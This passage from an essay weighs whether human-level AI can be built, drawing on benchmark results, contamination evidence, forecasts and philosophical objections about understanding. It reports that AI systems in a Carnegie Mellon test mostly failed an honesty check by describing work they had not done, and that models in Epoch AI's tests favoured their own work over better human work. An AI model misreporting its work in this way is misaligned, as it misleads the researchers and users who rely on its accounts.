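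Still, contamination cannot explain everything. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, has extended GDPval, a public set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, with tasks it keeps private. Mercor gives these scores:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
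| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scores 13 to 27 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. The model with the lowest public score has the highest private one, so public scores were a poor guide to which model was best. Some of the drop may be because the models had memorized public tasks, and some may be because the private tasks are harder. But a system that could only repeat its training material should score far below 58% on tasks it had never seen.

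Open mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, for which nobody has found an earlier proof, provide a cleaner test because the model has no answer to memorise. But a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, pointed out that the model had found existing papers he did not know about.

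Landgrebe and Smith predict that regularly renewed tests will show machines failing on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes). The mathematical results already contradict this prediction if it is taken literally. They would do better to reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, with rules that never change, whereas their argument is about open and changing environments. The argument from non-ergodicity would then survive, but they would have to concede that machines can do original work wherever the rules are fixed, and the argument would have to be tested on tasks without fixed rules.

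### What machines still do badly

Results on messier tasks are more mixed. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026 the leading models averaged 65% of the available marks, according to Hong and colleagues. The next month Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings mattered most. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

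The Remote Labor Index covers whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. One project, for example, is to re-create a client's engagement ring as a design. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026).

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, usually because the system described work it had not done. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact count is uncertain.

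Most of these tests compare machines with specialists. A typical person could not do Epoch AI's research or solve a problem in plasma physics either, so failing at them does not put a machine below human level. The weaknesses behind the failures matter more, because an ordinary employee learns which results the boss cares about and does not usually make up experiments. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His definition covers only tasks done on a computer, and he finds that the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

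Landgrebe and Smith's doubt fits this pattern best, since machines do worst where the goals are unclear and the work is long. If machines fell short because they lacked an immaterial intellect, as Adler thought, we would expect them to struggle first with abstract thought, where they are now strongest. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument also requires the weakness to be permanent. The success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, which does not look like a fixed barrier, though the rate could still level off far below 100%.

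The same figures undercut Allen and Greaves's argument. Whether or not AI research was speeding up in 2011, it is no longer reasonable to deny that it is speeding up now.

### How far away forecasters think it is

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job. AI failed at every task he gave it, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade, according to Hong and colleagues. Physical work may take longer. Understanding AI predicts that humanoid robots will need many years, perhaps decades, to become as flexible and reliable as human workers.

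Leaders of AI laboratories are more optimistic. Hassabis was reported in October 2026 to expect AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. He uses the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A machine could match a typical person at cognitive tasks long before robots had the dexterity for most physical work. Laboratory leaders also have a financial and reputational stake in rapid progress, which is a reason to discount their dates somewhat. A forecast also doesn't refute the view that human-level AI is impossible, since the forecasters may be wrong.

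### "It does it without understanding"

When a machine does something that doubters had ruled out, many people respond that it does not really understand what it is doing. Some of them had already allowed for machines that perform well, so better performance does not affect their positions. From the outset, Searle imagined a machine whose Chinese was as good as a native speaker's. Ross granted that machines might do sums more reliably than people. The Vatican accepted that AI can write text nobody can tell from human work, but said that it cannot think.

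Adler's case is different, because he predicted that machines would fail at conversation and explained this by their lack of an immaterial intellect. A follower of his can still say that a machine which converses well has no concepts, but only by giving up Adler's reason for the prediction, which was that a speaker needs concepts to converse well. That leaves a claim like Ross's, which is not about performance.

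Van Rooij and colleagues come close to making their claim impossible to test when they blame any convincing "decoy" on uncritical testing. They may well be right about a particular test, but if they say the same of every possible test, no performance could count against them. Landgrebe and Smith are fairer to their opponents because they describe in advance the kind of test they expect machines to fail.

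"Understanding" can mean an ability. Teachers judge whether a student understands a proof by asking the student to explain it, find a mistake in a faulty version or adapt it to a new problem. Someone who says that a machine lacks understanding in this sense is predicting what it will get wrong, and Epoch AI's finding that models miss the most important results is some evidence for that prediction. Engineers can try to fix such a weakness, and later tests can show whether they succeeded.

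"Understanding" can also mean the conscious experience of seeing why something is true. A machine might lack that experience and still pass every exam. Someone who objects only that machines lack it is not disputing that human-level AI can be built.
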